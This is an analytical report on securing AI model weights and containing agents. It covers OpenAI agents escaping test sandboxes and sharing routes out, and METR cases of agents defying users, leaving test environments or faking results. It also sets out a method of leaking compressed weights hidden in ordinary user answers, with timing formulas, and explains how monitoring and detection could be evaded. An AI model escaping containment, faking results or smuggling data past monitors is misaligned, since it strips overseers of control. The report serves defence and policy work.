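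The rules address nearly everything that went wrong in the tests at Irregular, but Anthropic has published no results from them. The closest evidence is a scan of its own recent tests, in which Anthropic found no model that had broken through the sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various faulty settings that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. If settings go wrong that often at a company that is looking for faults, testers need to check them before every run, as the rules require.

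### OpenAI's two repairs

OpenAI's first repair, the rebuilt package service of 6 July, is the clearest example of a failed fix. Agents tried three times that day to reach outside addresses and got error messages, so the repair worked against the old method. But they found another route less than 48 hours after the service came back.

The second repair, from 20 July, was much broader. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation from running, cut the research sandboxes off from the package service, and later removed the service from that environment. It also required each workload to run in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the agent's code from the physical computer.

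When OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, it also removed the copies of their weights from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Shutting a model down is the most reliable fix in the record, because a model that isn't running can't attack anyone, but it works only if the company finds every copy, and OpenAI missed some at first. It is also expensive, so a company is unlikely to do it in response to a warning as ambiguous as the one in June.

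The rest of OpenAI's plan is mostly meant to avoid relying on any single barrier. OpenAI now surrounds high-risk agents with two separate layers of network controls, and it is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environment regularly. The plan also sets out who can order a pause. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings about the incident, but no independent party has published an assessment of the fixes. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned fixes and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

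### Limits on outgoing data

The time that a limit on outgoing data gains is easy to work out. If a model's weights take up M bits and the network lets out r bits per second, copying them takes

t = M / r

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, which take up 3.6 terabytes. Copying them at 10 megabits per second takes about 33 days. If a thief first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, copying takes 25 hours.

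Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they usually stop at about a quarter of the original size because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage later with extra training. The researchers tested this on a small open-weight model from Alibaba that scored 56.5% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. After compression and retraining, the model scored 54.9% at about a fourteenth of its original size and 48.4% at about a twenty-eighth.

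A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to roughly a tenth of its size, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The researchers found signs that bigger models compress better. But for the biggest one, with 70 billion weights, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not run full tests of how well the model worked, so the 25-hour figure is a plausible warning that has not been confirmed by measurement.

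Brown and colleagues also consider a stricter defence, in which nothing can leave the servers except ordinary answers to customers. A thief who has broken in would then have to hide pieces of the weights in answers sent to accounts the thief controls. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The researchers assume that N is at most 200,000 and s is at most 0.1. At those maximums, the formula gives the following times.

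| What a typical user receives | Full weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The times in the table are based on 200,000 accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February used about 24,000, which would make each time about eight times longer. Even so, a limit offers little protection at a company whose servers send out video, because its ordinary traffic is so large. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that hold a language model's weights from those that send finished images and video to users.

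A delay also helps only if someone is looking for the thief. If the chance of detection is p per day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The researchers assume p is 0.1%, which in the case of text and images gives a thief an 89% chance of stealing even the full weights. If p were 5%, that chance would be about 0.2% for the full weights and 83% for compressed ones. Compression matters most when a company has fairly good monitoring and is relying on having months to detect a theft.

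The paper tests three defences against such a theft:

- **Weights that are harder to compress.** Extra training raised the cost of compression by a modest 3% to 10%.
- **Weights that keep changing.** The server regularly rearranges the numbers without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a cheap way to undo this for one layer, but recovering a whole model that way was much harder.
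- **A forensic watermark.** The owner hides a record of the time and place in each copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it after further training. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

The researchers favour the watermark because it needs few resources and is fairly robust. But like the watermark in Miqu, it can only help trace a leak afterwards.

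In 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Staff must approve each exception, which is safer than trying to list every forbidden destination. But the protection still depends on how secure the reachable services are, as OpenAI's agents showed. Neither a default block nor a list of forbidden destinations would stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

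### Who can reach the weights

An account has standing access if it can open the weights at any time without asking, and attackers can target any such account. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has an independent 0.1% chance per year of being compromised. With 1,000 accounts, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 63%, and with 50 accounts it is 5%. Some of these accounts are automated, because the programs that run a model have to load its weights. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access, but gives no figures.

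Two-person approval, in which software withholds access until a colleague agrees to the request, is meant to stop a lone insider or an outsider with one stolen password. It fails if colleagues approve requests without reading them or help the insider, as a colleague of Linwei Ding's at Google allegedly did by scanning Ding's badge. The rule doesn't cover accounts with standing access, so a company needs to reduce those first.

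Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and while they travel over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine could then copy them. Confidential computing protects against this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. The chip receives the key only after it proves that it is running approved software. Flaws in the chip or the approved software could still expose the weights.

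Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. These rankings are expert opinion, not test results, and none of the known incidents tested either measure. Three of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and stands to gain from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

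Anthropic reduced the number of accounts as part of its security drive of April 2026. Along with the 150 or so product engineers, researchers moved from training to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had returned by early summer. Setting aside this much other work is good evidence that Anthropic took the threat seriously, but not that the defences work. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations during the drive, especially those run by outside firms.

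In October, the security start-up Cathedral tried to get into Anthropic's own software and failed. This partial test is encouraging about the systems Anthropic had hardened, though only Anthropic has described the result.

### Measures that failed

Meta's application form for LLaMA controlled who received the weights, but not what those people did with them. Takedown notices from Anlatan, Meta and Anthropic failed too, because people had already saved copies.

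Closing accounts ended the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, at least on the accounts Anthropic found, but did much less to stop distillation.

### Log reviews, investigations, bounties and prosecutions

Reviewing old logs has worked for finding failures, since it uncovered all four of Anthropic's incidents at Irregular. The company discovered the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation improved the company's own work before that investigation began. The review also ended this series of incidents.

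The terms for outside investigators have also improved. METR's investigation of the Irregular incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can review transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users, leaving test environments or faking results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

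Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

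Even under the new arrangement, readers can't always check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement. That assessment was about the speed of AI research, not security, but security assessments will probably face the same problem, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers.

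Outsiders test a company's controls more directly by attacking them than by reading about them. METR (2026) describes one such attack on Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, which produced a 26-page report for the company and some published findings. Bug bounties work similarly. Hacktron's report led OpenAI to close a route to its main code repository, which OpenAI might not otherwise have done. A bounty shows that a particular hole existed and that the company fixed it, but gives little evidence about holes that nobody reported.

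Prosecutions come late and cannot remove copied files from wherever they went. A jury convicted Ding more than three and a half years after he began copying files. The case may discourage other employees, though there is no good way to measure that, and it is unlikely to discourage a foreign intelligence service whose officers never enter the United States.

### Tests that would settle the companies' claims

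Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors repeat their checks after serious incidents and automatically monitor settings that change quickly. That would help with measures that can lapse from one week to the next. Auditors would also have to attack the measures to learn whether they stop anyone. A company could allow this without exposing its real weights, for example by letting a hired team try to steal a file of random numbers as large as the weights.

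| Claim that rests on the company's word | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights | An auditor counts them, including automated ones, and compares the total with old records |
| A second Anthropic employee reviews each request for access to weights | Staff submit requests without a good reason, and an auditor counts the approvals |
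| Anthropic's network limits would slow a theft enough to catch it | A hired team tries to send out a dummy file, and an auditor records how much leaves before anyone notices |
| Anthropic's new monitor reliably stops escapes | Outsiders devise escape attempts its builders have not seen, then publish the misses and false alarms |
| OpenAI's monitoring would have raised the alarm in July | Independent researchers run it on the July logs mixed with logs of ordinary work |
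| OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds | An outside observer orders a stop without warning, at night as well as during the day |
| Testers check that every sandbox is sealed | An auditor secretly opens a harmless connection in some sandboxes and counts how many the testers find |

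## What does the record imply for more dangerous systems?

Most known failures did little damage, partly because the models involved couldn't do much harm. Future models may be able to help a small group build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Specialists who have read the same incident reports disagree about how worried to be. Much of the disagreement is about what to conclude from the absence of a known theft.

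### The case for pessimism

The pessimistic argument is that most of the failures came from ordinary carelessness, which doesn't improve just because a model becomes more dangerous. Files were public by default, or nobody checked whether a test machine could reach the internet. Some companies repeated a mistake within months. A testing firm that left its exercises connected to the internet for six months while Claude was running in them could do the same with a far more capable model.

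Nobody has publicly documented a developer keeping out a determined state attacker, either, though a developer that did so might well keep quiet about it. Gekker and colleagues write that states pose threats no company can handle alone. The leaders and experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI as the top priority. Governments mostly rely on deterrence against attacks they can't be sure of blocking, so the ranking suggests limited confidence in the companies' own defences.

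Models can now also break into well-built networks by themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no weak route for the model to find.

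GPT-6.2 Astra got into the network on all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

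The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched the safeguards off, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The missing security team probably matters most. Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against a developer's real network. At $168 an attempt, a thief would spend about $168,000 per success, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. But the thief would also have to fail about 999 times without anyone responding. When attacks are this cheap, a developer's security depends mainly on detecting them, which developers have often been slow to do.

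Newer models are not necessarily better at staying within bounds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The simulations ran without Astra's cyber classifiers, so the rate in public use may be much lower.

Jackson and Ford (2026) conclude from the July attack that governments, researchers and companies are unprepared even for existing systems (*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). They object that OpenAI chose its own investigators and decided what those investigators saw, and they expect the same after the next incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory".

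The last part of the pessimistic argument is that losing control of weights is permanent. A developer that guards its weights perfectly for nine years and loses control of them in the tenth can't regain it.

### The case for optimism

Optimists can point out that no leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of its best model's complete weights, that the known incidents did limited harm, and that companies usually fixed a fault within days of learning about it.

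People can be optimistic about security and still think it is hard. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage acknowledges that it seems hard to prevent distillation without making a product less useful, and that people take secrets with them when they change jobs. He also thinks companies are right to care about the downsides of security, since none is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor.

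We can infer little about spies from the lack of a known theft, and quick repairs can't bring back stolen weights. The evidence on harm also became less comforting in the autumn of 2026. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and attacks had not risen to match (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which criminals combined with cheap open models or illegally resold API access. But it said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Attackers were mostly using familiar methods faster, so ordinary security measures should still help.

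Defenders have the same tools. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His colleague Dave Chismon thinks attackers still have the advantage because they can use AI more freely. For example, a hospital has to test a patch before installing it on machines that patients depend on, while an attacker can try something and see if it works.

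Chismon's argument applies less to the leading AI developers. They have the strongest models, without safeguards, before anyone else, and they employ people who know how to use them. At $168 a run, a developer could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack a copy of its own network every day for about $61,000 a year. The strongest models also still fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

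Optimism therefore seems most reasonable about developers that attack their own systems continuously and fix what they find.

### Does theft matter if open-weight models soon catch up?

Some people think guarding weights is largely misplaced effort, because anyone will soon be able to download a model that is just as good. Muffett argues in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that protecting weights will become less important over time, and compares protecting them to past attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and copied music. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much if open models are only a couple of months behind, though he lists other reasons to steal them, such as removing the guardrails for use in surveillance or weapons development.

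The delay before open-weight models match closed ones is short, at least for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the delay was six to ten months. If the delay stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

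According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that people wrongly assume the delay is fixed and forget how much computing power and extra software a downloaded model needs. AISI's cost estimates suggest that computing power is not much of an obstacle. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with either Opus model.

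Open models also help defenders. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that guardrails on closed models can stop people from finding and patching security holes. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack on it.

AISI argues, against those who dismiss theft, that the delay before an equivalent open model comes out gives defenders time to prepare. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, also treats a lead of about six months as time to warn people and plan, if the closed models are themselves under control. A thief who copies a model soon after training gets it before defenders have used that time, and could attack flaws that they would have fixed by the time an open equivalent came out.

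The delay matters most for the most dangerous abilities. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, a few months of access might be enough to make one, and no software patch would protect the victims. An equivalent open model might also never appear, because developers could leave the relevant knowledge out of training or governments could forbid publication. A stolen copy would then be the only one outside the developer's control. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

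Muffett's examples are good evidence that attempts to control information tend to fail, but they don't show that failure is harmless. Copied music, for example, mostly cost record companies money. His argument works fairly well for a model whose main value is commercial, but badly for one that its developer would never publish and that no competitor is about to release.

However, there is a limit to what good security can achieve. If one company spends heavily to protect a model with a dangerous ability and another publishes a model with the same ability four months later, the first company has delayed public access to that ability by only four months.

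### How small risks add up

A risk that looks small for one company in one year can be large for a whole industry. If each developer has an independent chance p of losing a leading model's weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss in n lab-years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five developers has a 5% chance per year of losing control of a model or its weights, the chance of at least one loss over five years is 72%. At 1% per year, it is 22%. These rates are illustrative, but the public record is compatible with both.

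For the total risk to stay down at 5%, each developer's yearly risk would have to be about 0.2%, or one loss in roughly 490 years. Even if every theft became public, five developers would have to go almost 300 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. Evidence of very good security therefore has to come from testing the defences.

The rate probably won't stay constant either. If it starts at 1% and doubles every year as attackers get better tools, the chance of at least one loss over the five years is 81% instead of 22%.

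*Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that the rate might fall because developers would tighten security after a theft. Attackers might then get only "one chance", though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if they got many. Tighter security after a theft would reduce the number of later thefts but not the chance of the first, and it wouldn't happen if nobody noticed the first one. The prospect of having only one chance also gives a patient attacker a reason to wait for a model worth the risk. If attackers are waiting, the quiet years up to 2026 are even weaker evidence about the future.

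### When developers fail together

The formula assumes that developers' failures are independent, but developers share suppliers, software and testers. One mistake at Irregular affected four developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used Mercor, which suffered a breach. AISI, which tests models from several developers, had an incident of its own in July.

A shared tester is a particular problem if the same firm also checks security. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular evaluates models and audits security for both AI developers and governments. If the firm overlooks a type of fault in its own test environments, it may also overlook it when inspecting others'.

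Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections that looked separate. In the table, each developer's yearly risk stays at about 5%, and only the portion that comes from shared faults changes. In the middle row, a shared fault has a 2.5% chance each year of exposing all five developers, and each developer also has a 2.5% chance of losing its weights independently.

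| Source of the risk | At least one developer loses weights within five years | All five lose weights in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults only | 72% | About 1 in 640,000 |
| Half separate, half shared | 53% | 12% |
| Shared faults only | 23% | 23% |

Shared faults make it less likely that at least one developer loses a model, because failures tend to coincide, but far more likely that all five do. The chance of at least one loss matters most if a single stolen model is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that all five fail matters more if the world is relying on at least one developer to stay secure and help defend against a stolen model.

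The table probably makes sharing look better than it is, because it holds each developer's risk constant. Every supplier gives attackers another way in, and a supplier that serves five developers is a more rewarding target than one that serves only one. But a shared supplier can also warn all its customers quickly, as Irregular did, and fix a fault for everyone at once.

### Nuclear sites, biology laboratories and intelligence agencies

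Other organisations have guarded dangerous things for decades. Their records are longer than the AI industry's, and none is clean.

There is no publicly confirmed theft of a complete nuclear weapon, but people have stolen material for one. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took so little at a time that the plant attributed the shortage to normal losses, and police caught him by chance. A thief could similarly send out a model's weights too slowly to trigger an alarm. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, where the guards had become used to false alarms, and reached the building that stored its uranium.

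The comparison fails because uranium is a physical object. A careful inventory can reveal that some is missing, detectors can find it at a gate, and police can take it back. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Developers also have to run weights on many connected computers to earn money from them, while a nuclear site can keep its uranium in a vault.

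Barriers at high-containment laboratories have often failed when nobody was trying to break them. Within a year of the end of the 2003 SARS epidemic, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in laboratories, and the Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease reached English farms, probably through leaking drains at Pirbright, a site that a government laboratory shared with a vaccine company. The organisations knew that the pipes needed work but disagreed about who should pay. Irregular and Anthropic were similarly confused about who should make sure that a test was offline.

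American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report possible releases even if nobody falls ill. In the late 2010s they reported roughly 200 a year, nearly all of them minor. Regulators can use these reports to see how often barriers fail before anyone gets hurt. American AI law does not require comparable reports from AI developers.

Unlike a virus in a laboratory, however, OpenAI's agents searched for a way out and shared what they found. An outbreak also tends to get noticed, because sick people go to doctors. Laboratory accidents are therefore a reasonable guide to human carelessness, but they probably understate the risk from agents that look for gaps.

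The closest match for stolen weights is the theft of hacking tools from American intelligence agencies, because the tools were also valuable files that anyone could copy and use. In 2016 a CIA employee copied a large collection of these tools, and the agency found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. An internal inquiry could not determine more precisely than 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes how much he had taken. It concluded that if a foreign state had obtained the files and kept them private, the agency might still have been unaware of the theft.

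A group published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. In May 2017, about a month after one of these tools appeared online, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Defenders may similarly fail to make full use of the months before open-weight models catch up with the most capable closed models.

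The CIA and the NSA lost secrets despite having more money, stricter vetting and more experience of foreign spies than any AI company. But their job was harder in one respect, because thousands of their staff needed secret documents and tools every day, whereas a developer can keep its weights in a few places and let almost nobody copy them. The agencies' losses suggest that a developer should expect to lose research secrets to a determined state, but may be able to defend its weights if very few people and programs can reach them.

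### What a credible containment claim would state

A containment claim is a developer's statement that a model or its weights will stay where the developer intends. Most such claims so far are too vague for an outsider to test. A developer making a credible claim would name the attacker, give the evidence and specify what would prove the claim wrong. The table gives two invented examples.

| Part of the claim | For weights | For an agent in a hacking test |
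|---|---|---|
| What stays where | Every full copy stays on a listed set of machines, including those at cloud providers | The agent reaches only the systems named in its task |
| Attacker assumed | A criminal group with $1 million, one bribed employee and AI agents as good as GPT-6.2 Astra | The model itself, trying to get out and working with other agents |
| Evidence | Outside teams with those resources failed in 20 attempts to remove a dummy file | The model failed to escape in 20 supervised attempts inside a second sandbox |
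| What would refute it | A dummy file gets out, or a copy turns up on an unlisted machine | Any unlisted system receives traffic from the test |
| When it expires | After six months, or when a clearly better hacking model appears | When the model, its tools or the sandbox changes |

A description of an attacker has to include their tools as well as who they are. When Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had designed its security to stop criminals, no criminal had anything like GPT-6.2 Astra. By mid-2027 a criminal may be able to download an equivalent model. Anthropic's promise could then become much harder to keep without any change in its wording. Gekker and colleagues' experts rated standards for "adversary-calibrated" attack tests, which match a particular kind of attacker, as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security.

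The evidence should include the number of attempts and who made them. Twenty failed attempts are encouraging, but a 14% success rate would still produce twenty independent failures about 5% of the time. Claims about agents also shouldn't rely on good behaviour in tests, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It is safer to assume the model will try to escape, then show that it can't.

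The conditions for refuting a claim need the most care. If only a confirmed theft counts, a developer could lose its weights to a spy and keep making the claim for years, as the CIA's experience suggests. The conditions should therefore include failures that an outsider can provoke and observe, such as a dummy file leaving the network. The developer should also say in advance what it will do if such a failure occurs, for example stop training more capable models until an outside team has tried again to cause the failure and been unable to.
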